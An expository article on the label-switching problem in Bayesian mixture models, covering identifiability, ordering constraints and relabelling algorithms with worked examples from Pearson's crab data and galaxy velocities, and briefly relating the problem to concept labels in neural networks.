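# Interchangeable labels in mixture models and in learned concepts: how statisticians resolve label switching, and what it takes to fix what an AI system's concepts mean

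## Why a model can fit the data without fixing its labels

Label switching is a statistical problem that arises when a model sorts data into hidden groups and nothing in the fitting procedure determines which group gets which name. Swapping the names of groups 1 and 2 everywhere leaves the model's fit unchanged. Statisticians ran into the problem in the 1990s, once computer simulation let them fit such models routinely. Machine-learning researchers now encounter it in neural networks, where the interchangeable names belong to learned features and concepts.

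The models are older, and their best-known early use was on measurements of shore crabs. In 1893 the biologist Walter Weldon noticed that a histogram of the crabs' body measurements was lopsided, and wondered whether the population was splitting in two. A year later the statistician Karl Pearson fitted the sum of two bell curves to the histogram. Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, calls this story the creation myth of the field. Pearson's fit is a mixture model, in which each observation comes from one of k hidden groups, each with its own distribution. The groups are the model's components, and the number or name attached to a component is its label.

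### The likelihood and its symmetry

A mixture model produces an observation in two steps. Chance first picks a component, taking component j with probability wⱼ, its weight; the weights add up to one. The observation x then comes from that component's distribution, whose density is f(x; θⱼ). Here θⱼ stands for the component's own parameters, such as the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Nobody records the first step, so the density of what an observer sees is a weighted sum:

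p(x) = w₁ f(x; θ₁) + w₂ f(x; θ₂) + … + wₖ f(x; θₖ)

The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the density they give to the whole sample. For independent observations it is a product of such sums, one for each observation. With two components, whose weights are w and 1 − w, it looks like this before and after an exchange of names:

L(w, θ₁, θ₂) = ∏ᵢ [ w f(xᵢ; θ₁) + (1 − w) f(xᵢ; θ₂) ]

L(1 − w, θ₂, θ₁) = ∏ᵢ [ (1 − w) f(xᵢ; θ₂) + w f(xᵢ; θ₁) ]

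The two lines are equal because the order of the terms in a sum does not matter. With k components there are k! orders (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), or 24 for four components and 3,628,800 for ten. All of them have the same likelihood. Collecting more data does not help, because each new observation multiplies the likelihood by a factor that is also unchanged when the components are reordered. A case study from Stan, a software project for Bayesian statistics, mentions this in passing.

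### What unlimited data can settle

A model is identifiable when different parameter values always produce different distributions of data, so that someone with unlimited observations could work out the true values. Mixture models do not meet this definition, because swapping two components' labels changes the parameter values but not the distribution. Statisticians therefore use a weaker condition, identifiability up to permutation, which holds when any two sets of parameter values that produce the same distribution differ only in how they number the components. Unlimited data then determine everything except which label goes with which component.

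Some mixtures fail to meet even this standard. Yakowitz and Spragins found the exact condition in 1968, and Holzmann, Munk and Gneiting restate it in *Identifiability of finite mixtures of elliptical distributions*: the component densities must be linearly independent. This means that, for any finite number of different densities f₁, …, fₘ from the family in use, c₁f₁ + … + cₘfₘ equals zero everywhere only if every c is zero.

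If two different mixtures had the same density, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination that equals zero even though some of its c's are not zero. Conversely, given such a combination, moving the negative terms to the other side and rescaling produces two different mixtures with the same density.

*Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* (Teicher, 1963) had already shown that normal distributions meet the condition. Uniform distributions do not, because a uniform distribution from 0 to 2 is also an equal mixture of one from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 2. Holzmann and colleagues give a less obvious example, a triangular density that equals a mixture of three narrower triangular densities with weights 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. No amount of data from that density could reveal whether one group produced it or three, which is a much more serious problem than not knowing which label belongs to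 which group.

Theorists still aim for identifiability up to permutation. In *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families*, Hulsman, Balsells-Rodas and Magliacane (2026) study time series that switch between hidden regimes, and give conditions under which the data determine the regimes except for their numbering. They note that leaving the numbering open is standard.

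Green objects to calling any of this a failure of identifiability. In Green's view, the numbers 1 to k are an artefact of how people write the formula, and the proper target is the mixing distribution, which places weight wⱼ on the parameter value θⱼ and has no numbering. For normal mixtures, the data do determine the mixing distribution. This seems mathematically right, and anyone who uses a mixture only as a flexible curve to fit an awkward histogram can accept it without losing anything.

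This is less comforting to someone in Weldon's position, who cares about the groups. Green warns that even where "group 1" has a real meaning in the population, nobody can expect component 1 of the fitted model to have that meaning automatically.

### Posteriors with k! copies of every peak

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over parameter values that expresses what the analyst believed before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, which expresses what the analyst should believe afterwards. An analyst with no reason to treat component 1 differently from component 2 will use a symmetric prior, meaning one whose density stays the same when the labels are permuted. Because the likelihood is also symmetric, the posterior is too.

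Therefore, if the posterior has one peak, or mode, under one labelling, it has k! modes in all. The marginal posterior of a parameter, which is its distribution after averaging over everything else, is also the same for every component. For example, the mean of component 1 has the same marginal posterior as the mean of component 2, whatever the data. Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005) build their review, *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, on these two results.

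Analysts rarely have a formula for such a posterior, so they sample from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The method generates a long chain of parameter sets, called draws, each produced at random from the one before. The rules for producing them ensure that the fraction of draws in any region approximates that region's posterior probability. Averaging a quantity over the draws therefore estimates its posterior mean.

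For mixtures the usual version is a Gibbs sampler, which Diebolt and Robert introduced in the early 1990s. It alternates between two steps. Given the current parameters, the sampler computes each observation's classification probabilities, the chances that it came from each component:

wⱼ f(xᵢ; θⱼ) / [ w₁ f(xᵢ; θ₁) + … + wₖ f(xᵢ; θₖ) ]

It then assigns the observation to a component at random, using those probabilities. Once every observation is assigned, the observations in each component form an ordinary sample, and the sampler uses these samples to draw new weights and parameters. Then it goes back to the first step.

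A chain that runs long enough will visit all k! copies of a mode. When it crosses from one copy to another, components exchange labels between draws, which is label switching in the strict sense. This is inconvenient, but it is also a sign that the chain is exploring properly. Jasra and colleagues treat visiting every labelling as a minimum requirement for convergence, and Gibbs samplers often fail to meet it. Jasra and colleagues simulated 100 data points from four equally weighted normal groups with means of −3, 0, 3 and 6 and ran a Gibbs sampler for 150,000 iterations. The output looked excellent, with one component at each mean, but the labels held steady only because the chain had stayed in one of the 24 modes.

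Whether that matters is debatable. Celeux, Hurn and Robert, whom Jasra and colleagues quote, had called exploring all the copies redundant from a statistical viewpoint, since each copy carries the same information. But a posterior may also have modes that are not copies, where the components themselves differ and explain the data differently. A chain that cannot cross between copies may well miss those modes too, and the analyst cannot know beforehand whether they exist.

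### What averaging does to the components

Take two normal groups with true means of −1 and 3, and enough data that every draw puts one mean very near −1 and the other very near 3. In half the draws of a converged chain, component 1 is the group at −1. In the other half it is the group at 3. The posterior mean of μ₁, the mean of component 1, is therefore

½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1

and the posterior mean of μ₂ is 1 as well. Neither group is anywhere near 1. If the groups are equally large and each has a standard deviation of 1, observations around 1 are only about a quarter as dense as observations around −1 or 3, so the summary places both groups in the gap between them.

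The stated uncertainty is also misleading. Across draws, μ₁ has a standard deviation of about 2, which more data will not shrink, even though every draw locates both groups precisely. If the groups make up 30% and 70% of the population, the weight of component 1 still averages 50%. Stan's *Label switching in mixture models* gives this as a general rule for two components, true "no matter what the data are". An observation at 3 has a probability near 0 of belonging to component 1 in half the draws and near 1 in the rest, which averages to one half. Only quantities that don't depend on the labels are unaffected, such as the sum of the two means, which is 2 in every draw.

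The same thing happens with real measurements in Pearson's crab data, the ratios of forehead breadth to body length for 1,000 crabs that Weldon sampled at Naples. Jasra and colleagues refitted the data with two normal components and symmetric priors, and kept the last 88,000 draws of a reversible jump sampler, which can also change the number of components as it runs. The two components had the same posterior means, and each crab's probability of belonging to either component was close to one half.

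The measurements are useful for sorting the crabs, even though those probabilities make them look useless. The posterior density of each component's mean had two distinct peaks, one for each apparent group, but averaging the draws hid this information. Jasra and colleagues had permuted the labels "for effect", so the result illustrates what a sampler would produce if it moved freely between labellings, but isn't evidence of how often samplers do so unaided.

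### Reporting a single best fit

Pearson did not have this problem in 1894, because he reported a single fit and did no averaging. He chose the mixture's five parameters (two means, two standard deviations and a weight) so that its first five moments, the averages of x, x², x³ and so on, matched those of the data. *Moment Varieties of Gaussian Mixtures* (Améndola, Faugère and Sturmfels, 2015) retraces the calculation, whose main step is solving an equation of degree nine for the product of the two means, each measured from the overall mean.

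Swapping the two means doesn't change their product, so Pearson's equation doesn't depend on which group is labeled first. The labels are assigned only at the end, when the two means are found as the roots of a quadratic and whoever is doing the algebra chooses which root to write first. Améndola and colleagues count eighteen solutions where the equation has nine, and attribute the factor of two to label swapping. Pearson's preferred fit had about 41% of the crabs in a group with mean 0.633 and the rest in a group with mean 0.657.

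Analysts today who want a single answer usually look for the parameter values with the highest likelihood or the highest posterior density. This avoids the averaging problem, since a single fit to the groups at −1 and 3 will give values close to −1 and 3. But the highest point has k! copies, and which one the computer finds depends largely on where the search starts. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) notes that the standard search method, the EM algorithm, depends heavily on its starting values. (EM resembles the Gibbs sampler, but uses best estimates instead of random draws.) Two analysts with the same crabs and the same software can therefore get the same two groups in opposite order without either making a mistake.

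The averaging problem can also arise when an analyst refits the model to many resampled versions of the data to see how much the estimates vary, because the analyst must again reconcile many sets of labels. The same overview passes on the advice to start each new search from the original estimate. This keeps the labels consistent from one refit to the next but does not fix what they mean.

Jasra and colleagues also object that a single best fit discards rival explanations of the data. The crab data illustrate this. According to McMaster University's *Karl Pearson's crab data*, Pearson found a second solution that split the population 53 to 47. This was not a relabelling of the first solution, and he rejected it because it agreed less well with the sixth moment. In a refit reported on the same page, using a program called MIX, the search moved back and forth between ratios of 6:4 and 4:6,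 and no fit was significantly better than another. A single skewed curve, a Weibull distribution, also fits acceptably at the 1% level. The two-component fit is therefore weak evidence that there were two kinds of crab.

Suppose there were two groups. A zoologist would want to know which was the old stock and which the new variety, but Pearson's numbers can't be used to tell. One group has a slightly smaller ratio of forehead to body than the other, and the likelihood is the same whichever group we call "the new variety". The zoologist would need information from outside the histogram, such as a few crabs whose ancestry was already known.

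The difficulty extends beyond the crab data and beyond likelihoods. A fitting or training procedure scores a model by an objective, such as a likelihood, a posterior density or a training loss. If exchanging two names leaves the objective unchanged, the names must get their meaning from something else. The same applies to concept-based models, neural networks that map an input to named concepts and compute a prediction from those, whenever the concepts could trade names without making the predictions worse. Statisticians first tried to supply the missing meaning with an ordering rule, such as making component 1 the one with the smaller mean.

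## Ordering constraints and why they often fail, 1994 to 2001

An ordering constraint is a rule that only one labelling of the components can satisfy, such as "means in rising order". An analyst can also order by variance or weight. Diebolt and Robert used an ordering constraint in 1994, and Richardson and Green (1997) made one their default in *On Bayesian Analysis of Mixtures with an Unknown Number of Components*. Statisticians also call such a rule an identifiability constraint. Jasra and colleagues add the word "artificial" because analysts usually choose the rule for convenience rather than from knowledge of the groups.

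The rule works for a single best fit. Two analysts who fit Pearson's crab data and list the smaller mean first will report the two groups in the same order. Problems arise when an analyst wants to average thousands of draws.

### What the rule does to the prior

Let C be the set of parameter values that obey the rule. Apart from ties, which have probability zero, any set of parameter values has exactly one reordering in C. So C and its reorderings divide the whole parameter space into k! pieces, and a symmetric prior p gives each piece probability 1/k!. Restricting p to C leaves a total probability of only 1/k!, so the restricted prior needs a factor of k! to add up to one:

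p_C(θ) = k! p(θ) if θ is in C, and 0 otherwise

Richardson and Green write their prior with the component means in order. This prior is no longer symmetric, and it can be more informative than it seems. In their analysis of galaxy velocities, every component mean has the same normal prior, centred on about 21.7 thousand km/s with a standard deviation of about 25 thousand. When six such means are put in order, the prior expected value is about −10 thousand km/s for the smallest and about 54 thousand for the largest.

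The analyst does not have to impose the rule while the chain is running. Take any region A inside C. Sorting puts a draw into A exactly when the draw was already in A or in one of its k! − 1 reorderings, and a symmetric posterior gives all of these the same probability. Therefore

Pr(sorted draw is in A | data) = k! × Pr(draw is in A | data)

and this is the posterior that p_C would have produced. Stephens proved the result in 1997. It means that an analyst can run an unconstrained sampler, sort each draw afterwards, and then try a different rule on the same draws.

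Sorting afterwards is also safer than enforcing the order during sampling. Richardson and Green's sampler rejected any proposed set of means that would change the order. In the discussion printed with their paper, Christian Robert warned that such a constraint can trap a Gibbs sampler and slow its convergence.

### Choosing a rule by looking at the output

Richardson and Green tried two ordering rules on 250 points simulated from an equal mixture of two normal distributions, with means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 1.5 and 1. The two distributions overlap to form one lopsided hump. When they sorted the draws by variance, the posterior of each mean had two peaks, because the labels had switched in about half the draws. Sorting by mean gave clearer single peaks for the weights, means and standard deviations, though some switching remained. They advise trying several rules and keeping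 the one that gives the clearest picture. Jasra and colleagues agree, and treat extra peaks and exaggerated skewness as signs of a bad rule.

Sometimes every ordering is bad. In the same printed discussion, Matthew Stephens described 100 observations from three normal components. One had a mean near 0 and a low variance, another had a mean near 5 and a high variance, and the last had a mean near 5 and a low variance. Stephens took 10,000 draws. Sorting by mean failed to separate the two components near 5, and sorting by variance failed to separate the two narrow ones. Any two of these components differ plainly in some respect, but neither the mean nor the variance distinguishes all three. (Stephens got a sensible labelling from an early relabelling algorithm.)

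### Overlapping components

In a plot of the posterior for two means, with μ₁ on one axis and μ₂ on the other, the two copies of the mode are mirror images across the diagonal μ₁ = μ₂. The ordering constraint keeps only what lies on one side of that line. If the components are far apart, there is almost no posterior mass near the diagonal, and the constraint keeps one whole copy. If they are close, each copy extends across the diagonal, so the constraint cuts off part of one copy and replaces it with the part of the other that crosses the line.

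Sorting draws by their means can bias the estimates. Suppose that under a correct labelling the two means have independent normal posteriors, centred on 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first mean exceeds the second in about 24% of draws, and sorting wrongly swaps the labels in all of those. The sorted means average −0.2 and 1.2 instead of 0 and 1. Sorting also distorts the estimates of the other parameters, because a component's weight and variance move with its label. If the components make up 90% and 10% of the population, their sorted weights average 71% and 29%.

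The best-known real example uses the speeds at which distant galaxies in the direction of Corona Borealis are moving away from ours. Postman, Huchra and Geller published 83 such velocities in 1986, and statisticians usually drop one and analyse 82. Jasra and colleagues fitted six normal components, since Richardson and Green had found the most support for between five and seven. They kept 20,000 draws from a Gibbs sampler and sorted each draw by its means. Even then, the posteriors of the second and fifth means had more than one peak. They compared the sorted averages with those from a relabelling algorithm, which permutes each draw so that all the draws agree as well as possible. The estimates are in thousands of km/s:

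| Component | Sorted by mean | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.07 | 9.71 |
| 2 | 16.46 | 19.01 |
| 3 | 19.90 | 19.88 |
| 4 | 22.21 | 22.71 |
| 5 | 25.62 | 22.86 |
| 6 | 34.84 | 32.92 |

Both columns add up to 127.1 because they average the same draws, and permuting the labels within a draw does not change the sum of its means. The ends of the sorted column are further apart because sorting gives label 1 the smallest of the six means in every draw and label 6 the largest, so no other labelling can give label 1 a lower average or label 6 a higher one.

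The sorted estimates for components 1 and 6 both fall outside the range of the data. The midpoint and range that Richardson and Green give for these 82 velocities imply that the slowest galaxy moves at about 9.2 and the fastest at about 34.3. Empty components are a likely cause. When the sampler assigns no galaxies to a component, its mean comes from the prior alone and can land far from any data. Sorting then labels it 1 or 6 and shifts other components along by one. Richardson and Green's own galaxy runs had 0.57 empty components on average.

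We don't know that the relabelled column is correct either. Jasra and colleagues say only that they believe it reflects one of the 720 copies of the mode. If it is roughly right, the mean is a very poor way to distinguish the fourth and fifth components, because their means differ by only 0.15.

### Several dimensions

In many mixtures, each observation has several measurements, so a component's mean is a list of numbers. Suppose three components have means (0, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 0). Ordering by the first coordinate cannot separate the first two components, and ordering by the second cannot separate the first and third. Ordering by some combination of the coordinates may work, but to find it the analyst needs to know roughly where the components are, which the analysis was meant to discover. Jasra and colleagues call finding a suitable constraint in such problems "almost impossible".

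Le Minh, Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *A variational framework for modal estimation*, order components as a dictionary orders words, by the first coordinate, then by the second if the first is tied, and so on. They prove that this rule picks exactly one labelling whenever the components are all different, and use it to get unique parameter values for their theorems. For averaging draws, the rule is no better than sorting by whichever coordinate the analyst listed first, because exact ties almost never happen with continuous parameters.

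### Label switching as a check on the sampler

Sorting also hides whether the chain has visited every copy of a mode. A chain that has not done so has not converged, and an analyst can check this without extra work on the unsorted draws.

In Jasra and colleagues' four-group simulation, the Gibbs sampler stayed in one of the 24 copies. They then ran a tempered sampler on the same data. Tempering raises the posterior density to a power below one, which lowers the peaks and fills in the valleys. The chain moves through progressively flatter versions of the posterior and returns step by step to the original, where the sampler accepts or rejects the point it has reached. It accepted only 0.7% to 3% of these moves, but each accepted move could take the chain a long way, and the chain visited 22 of the 24 copies. Celeux, Hurn and Robert had already recommended tempering for mixtures in *Computational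 and Inferential Difficulties with Mixture Posterior Distributions* (2000), because standard samplers tend to stay near one mode. If the groups in each draw were sorted by mean, the two runs would probably look much the same, and the analyst could not tell which sampler had been stuck.

A sampler that gets stuck in one mode is a problem when the posterior has other modes that are not copies of it. Richardson and Green built a case where they knew the right answer. They drew 50 points from a normal group at 2.5 and 50 from one at 4, then added the mirror image of every point on the other side of zero. A three-component fit can use two components for the right-hand cluster and one for the left, or the reverse, so the middle mean should be positive in exactly half the draws. A sampler with three components and its means held in order was still far from an even split after more than 6,000 sweeps.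 A sampler that could also change the number of components moved between the two fits far more easily. Richardson and Green could see the failure only because they had made the data symmetrical. Label symmetry provides a similar test for any mixture, as long as an ordering constraint hasn't removed it.

Sylvia Frühwirth-Schnatter's random permutation sampler (2001) guarantees label switching by shuffling the labels at random in each iteration. Shuffling doesn't change the posterior density, so the sampler always accepts the new labels and soon covers all k! labellings evenly. The analyst then plots the draws, looks for a parameter that separates the clusters, and sorts by it, which is a good way to choose an ordering constraint. But shuffling produces label switching even when the sampler otherwise stays near one mode, so the switching no longer shows that the sampler is exploring. Jasra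 and colleagues therefore consider the method appropriate only when there are no other genuine modes. Their own crab analysis had another such mode, which a sampler with a fixed number of components failed to reach.

### Are different constraints different models?

Celeux, Hurn and Robert objected to ordering constraints mainly because the conclusions depend on which constraint the analyst picks, which they called "disturbing". Jasra and colleagues replied that this is "only to be expected, since different constraints correspond to different models".

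The reply is formally correct, because sorting by mean and sorting by variance put the prior on different regions, but it doesn't help the analyst choose between them. Bayesians usually compare models by the probability of the observed data under each model, averaged over its prior. For an ordering constraint, that average is k! times the integral of likelihood times prior over C. By symmetry, this equals the integral over the whole space, so it is the same for every ordering constraint. All ordering constraints also lead to the same predictions about future observations, so no data could favour one over another.

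Sorting by mean and sorting by variance seem best described as estimating different quantities. Sorting by mean estimates the smallest of the k means, and sorting by variance estimates the mean of the narrowest component. Both quantities are well defined, and either may be worth knowing, but it is a mistake to read one of them as the mean of a particular group.

Sometimes the order is what people mean by the name. One of Richardson and Green's data sets records the activity of an enzyme in the blood of 245 people, and the original researchers wanted to identify slow and fast metabolisers. The component with the lowest mean activity is therefore "slow" by definition. But in the fit with three components, the third has the highest mean and is also very wide, so the people assigned to it lie on both sides of those assigned to the second. Calling the third component "the fastest metabolisers"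 would include people with less enzyme activity than the middle group.

Frühwirth-Schnatter suggested that an expert could supply the ordering when the parameters have a physical meaning. Jasra and colleagues find this reasonable but think such knowledge belongs in the prior.

### Ordering inside a neural network

Ordering constraints are still in use, though careful users no longer rely on them alone. Kucharský and Bürkner (2025), in *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models*, train neural networks on simulated data sets so that they can produce approximate posterior draws for a new data set almost at once. The cost of training is paid in advance, or amortized. To keep labels fixed, they have the network produce the first mean and then the logarithm of each gap between neighbouring means:

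θ₁ = μ₁, θⱼ = log(μⱼ − μⱼ₋₁) for j > 1

Since the exponential of any number is positive, the means come out in rising order whatever the network produces.

Kucharský and Bürkner say that ordering has several drawbacks when used by itself, so they combine it with priors that already separate the components. In their first example, the priors for the three means are centred on −2, 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. They generate training examples by drawing from these priors and discarding any draw that is out of order. They keep about 84% of draws. If all k components had the same prior, they would keep only one draw in k!, which is one in six for three components and one in 3.6 million for ten. They acknowledge that the method would become infeasible with less separation or many more components.

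On the simulated data sets used for comparison, the networks' posteriors were nearly identical to those from Stan. This is good evidence that the networks had learned the ordered posterior, but the comparison does not test whether ordering was a sensible choice, because the Stan model used the same constraint. In a second example, with two hidden states that alternate over time, the estimates of how often the states change were poor when the two means were less than two thirds of a standard deviation apart.

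### Sampling only the sorted region

*Folded Transport MCMC* (Hu, 2026) again constrains the sampler itself. The chain stays in the sorted region, where the target density is k! times the original posterior. Its proposals come from a normalising flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into approximate posterior draws and whose density is easy to compute. The sampler folds each proposal into the region by sorting it, and sums the flow's density over all k! reorderings to keep the acceptance step correct.

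The main benefit is a better convergence diagnostic. Let h be the logarithm of the target density divided by the proposal density, and let osc(h) be the difference between its highest and lowest values. The spectral gap γ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how fast the chain converges, satisfies

γ ≥ 2 / (1 + exp(osc(h)))

With a perfect proposal, h is constant and the bound equals 1. If the flow covers some copies of the mode badly, osc(h) becomes large and the bound is useless, even if the chain is working. The version Hu computes is a diagnostic rather than a guarantee, because it leaves out the tails of the posterior and the most extreme 5% of density ratios.

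On simulated mixtures with two components, folding raised this diagnostic from 0.366 to 0.820. With four components, and so 24 copies, it rose from 0.0043 to 0.624, a factor of 145. The chain did not become 145 times faster, and Hu says that folding does not mainly improve the speed of mixing. In a comparison with three components, each draw was worth 0.54 independent draws with folding, 0.61 without it, and 0.48 with the random permutation sampler.

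A harder test used 500 observations from three normal groups with means of 0, 3 and 6. Without folding, the flow could not represent the six copies and the chain accepted almost no proposals. With folding, the chain accepted 96% of proposals and estimated the means as −0.12, 2.95 and 5.98. The random permutation sampler estimated the means just as well, at −0.11, 3.02 and 5.99, and its plots showed clear label switching, but it accepted only 0.1% of proposals. This confirms the old worry that label switching is not evidence of convergence when the sampler produces it by shuffling the labels. Accurate estimates were not evidence of convergence either, because sorting the draws from the chain without folding also gave good means.

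The frozen chain's unsorted estimates, 1.15, 5.60 and 2.07, look more like an average over several labellings than estimates from one mode, perhaps because separate chains froze in different modes. Hu attributes them to the single mode in which the chain was stuck, but that cannot be quite right, because a single mode would give the sorted values in some order.

Two limits are more serious. The flow learns from posterior draws from another sampler (for the 500 observations, a preliminary run of 200,000 steps), so the training data may also lack a mode that the first sampler missed. Folding also has the same weakness as sorting when the region's boundary cuts through a mode. When Hu tested this with two overlapping banana-shaped clusters, the full value of osc(h) rose from 30.7 to 58.4, although the trimmed diagnostic improved slightly.

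The same difficulty appears in Hu's real application, the vibrations of a tall building during Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018. Three natural frequencies lie close together, at an estimated 0.804, 0.838 and 0.873 Hz. The ordinary chain swapped their labels on 17% of its steps, while the folded chain never did. But the folded diagnostic was only 0.0018, which Hu attributes to the near-ties at the boundary. An engineer also wants to know which frequency belongs to which direction of sway, but the sorted labels show only which frequency is lowest, middle or highest in each draw.

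## Relabelling algorithms, 1997 to 2016

An ordering constraint uses one number for each component, whereas a relabelling algorithm compares whole draws and permutes the labels in each one to match the rest. Matthew Stephens developed the first such algorithms in his 1997 doctoral thesis, and Gilles Celeux published another in 1998. In *Dealing with label switching in mixture models* (2000), Stephens gave the general method that most later work builds on.

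Analysts need a relabelling algorithm even if their sampler never switches labels. Programs such as Stan run several chains at once, and *Alleviating Label Switching with Optimal Transport* notes that each chain is likely to settle on a different labelling.

### A loss that ignores the names

Stephens started from decision theory, where an analyst sets a penalty, or loss, for each way a report could be wrong. Let L₀(a, θ) be the loss from report a (called an action) when the true parameter values are θ. The analyst chooses the action with the lowest average loss over the posterior.

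In the earlier example with two groups at −1 and 3, half the draws list the means as (−1, 3) and half as (3, −1). Under squared error, reporting (1, 1) gives a loss of 2² + 2² = 8 on every draw. Reporting (−1, 3) gives a loss of 0 on half the draws and 4² + 4² = 32 on the others, an average of 16. The report (1, 1) therefore has the lower average loss, although it is useless because neither group has a mean of 1.

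Stephens replaced L₀ with its minimum over all permutations σ of the labels:

L(a, θ) = min over σ of L₀(a, σ(θ))

The loss function now compares the reported estimate with each draw under whichever labelling gives the smallest loss. The estimate (−1, 3) has zero loss on every draw, while (1, 1) still has a loss of 8.

To find the best report from N draws, an analyst has to minimise

L₀(a, σ₁(θ₁)) + L₀(a, σ₂(θ₂)) + … + L₀(a, σ_N(θ_N))

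over the report a and a separate permutation for each draw. With four components and 10,000 draws there are 24 to the power 10,000 combinations of permutations, so nobody can try them all. Stephens's algorithm alternates between two easier steps. It holds the permutations fixed and finds the best report, then holds the report fixed and finds the best permutation for each draw separately.

Neither step can raise the total, so the procedure eventually stops. It may stop at a local minimum rather than the lowest possible total, so Jasra and colleagues advise running it from several well-separated starting points. K-means clustering works the same way, alternating between computing cluster centres and assigning each point to the nearest one.

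### The Kullback-Leibler algorithm by hand

In Stephens's best-known version, the report is a table of classification probabilities. Each draw produces a table P with a row for each observation and a column for each component, and the analyst wants one table Q to represent them all. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

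D(P‖Q) = sum over i and j of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

It equals zero when the tables are identical. For fixed permutations, the best Q is simply the average of the permuted tables, so the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with the labels as the sampler left them.
2. Average the tables to get Q.
3. For each draw, find the permutation of its columns that brings it closest to Q.
4. If the total divergence has fallen, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

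Suppose there are three observations, two components and two draws. The table shows the probabilities for component 1. Subtracting each from one gives the corresponding probability for component 2.

| Observation | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Plain average | Draw 2 swapped | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.525 | 0.85 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.450 | 0.30 | 0.250 |

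Both draws group the first two observations together and separate the third, but the plain averages are all near one half. With natural logarithms, draw 1 has a divergence from the plain averages of 0.63 with its current labels and 0.89 with them swapped, so the algorithm keeps its labels. Draw 2 has a divergence of 0.59 with its current labels and 0.39 with them swapped, so the algorithm swaps them. The new averages are 0.875, 0.775 and 0.25, and the total divergence falls from 1.22 to 0.02. The next pass changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

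If both draws had started with their labels reversed, the algorithm would have stopped at 0.125, 0.225 and 0.75 for component 1, with the same total of 0.02, so the loss does not favour either solution.

### The assignment problem

Step 3 seems to require a search through k! permutations for every draw. The search is unnecessary because the divergence is a sum of separate costs, one for each pairing of a component with a label. Giving label j to the draw's component l costs

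c(l, j) = sum over i of pᵢₗ log(pᵢₗ / qᵢⱼ)

The algorithm therefore needs only a table of k² costs, from which it must choose one cell in each row and each column so that the chosen costs have the lowest total. This is the assignment problem, familiar from allocating workers to jobs. Here is an invented example with three components:

| Component | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 |
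| B | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 7 |

A greedy search takes the cheapest cell first (A gets label 1), then the cheapest of those still available (C gets label 2), and is left with B and label 3, for a total of 15. The Hungarian algorithm does better. It subtracts the smallest entry in each row from that row (1, 2 and 5), and then the smallest entry in each column from that column (0, 1 and 2). Every complete assignment uses exactly one cell from each row and column, so each subtraction lowers all the totals equally and cannot change which assignment is best. The result is:

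| Component | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B must take label 1, which leaves label 2 for A and label 3 for C. All three cells are zero and no cell is negative, so no assignment can have a lower total. In the original table, this assignment totals 2 + 2 + 7 = 11. In larger tables, the zeros may not allow a complete assignment at first, so the algorithm adjusts the rows and columns further until they do.

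The computation grows roughly with the cube of k. For ten components, the algorithm uses a table of 100 entries instead of checking 3.6 million permutations. Fu's *relabel*, a routine in software for clustering gene-expression data, runs Stephens's method this way, and researchers now use the same algorithm to match features between neural networks.

### Matching each draw to a pivot

Stephens's algorithm has to store every table of probabilities. For 15,000 draws, 280 observations and nine components, that is 37.8 million numbers. Many later methods save time or memory by comparing each draw with a single reference labelling, called a pivot.

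Marin, Mengersen and Robert proposed pivotal reordering in 2005. The method takes the draw with the highest posterior density as the pivot, then permutes the labels of every other draw to minimise the Euclidean distance between its parameters and the pivot's. Permuting a list of numbers does not change the sum of their squares, so minimising this distance is the same as maximising the sum of products of matching parameters.

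A weakness of this simple method is that the means dominate the sum if they are much larger numbers than the variances and weights. With means alone, the sum of products is highest when the means are paired in order of size, which is just sorting. In *An artificial allocations based solution to the label switching problem*, Papastamoulis and Iliopoulos applied pivotal reordering to the galaxy data and obtained six means, all within 0.25 thousand km/s of those Jasra and colleagues got by sorting.

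Papastamoulis and Iliopoulos match allocations instead of parameters. An allocation is the list of components to which a draw assigns the observations. The allocations (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1) describe the same grouping under different names, and allocations that differ only in this way form an equivalence class. Their Equivalence Classes Representatives (ECR) algorithm picks the member of a draw's class that agrees with a pivot allocation on the most observations, then permutes the draw's parameters to match. The number of agreements is again a sum of entries from a k-by-k table, so an assignment routine can find the best permutation.

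They compared the two methods on 160 observations from three normal groups with means of −20, 20 and 21. The last two groups overlap so much that the sampler left one component empty in almost 17% of draws. An empty component's mean is drawn from the prior and could be anywhere from about −110 to 151. Pivotal reordering gives this mean the label of a real group, and its estimates of the three means were −20.59, 17.62 and 23.08. ECR gives the empty component whichever label is left over, and its estimates were much closer to the true means, at −19.96, 20.46 and 19.61. But judging by their weights, the last two are in the wrong order, since the smaller group should have the higher mean.

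In a harder test, 600 observations came from five groups with means of 19, 19, 23, 29 and 33. For long stretches the sampler merged the two groups at 19 and split the group at 33 in two. After ECR, four labels were steady, but the values of the fifth gathered around 19 and between 30 and 33. Its average was 25.28, where there is no group, because the posterior contained two different explanations of the data and the average mixed them, not because of a labelling error. Papastamoulis and Iliopoulos suggest clustering the relabelled draws and summarising each explanation separately, which is sensible but requires the analyst to look for more than one explanation.

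ECR depends on a good pivot, so Rodriguez and Walker (2014) proposed two versions that improve the pivot as they run. The first starts from a random pivot, relabels all the draws, gives each observation its most common label, and repeats until the pivot stops changing. Papastamoulis (2015), who describes the *label.switching* software package containing eight of these methods, warns that the final pivot may not be good. The second version updates the pivot from the classification probabilities, so it must store the same large table as Stephens's algorithm.

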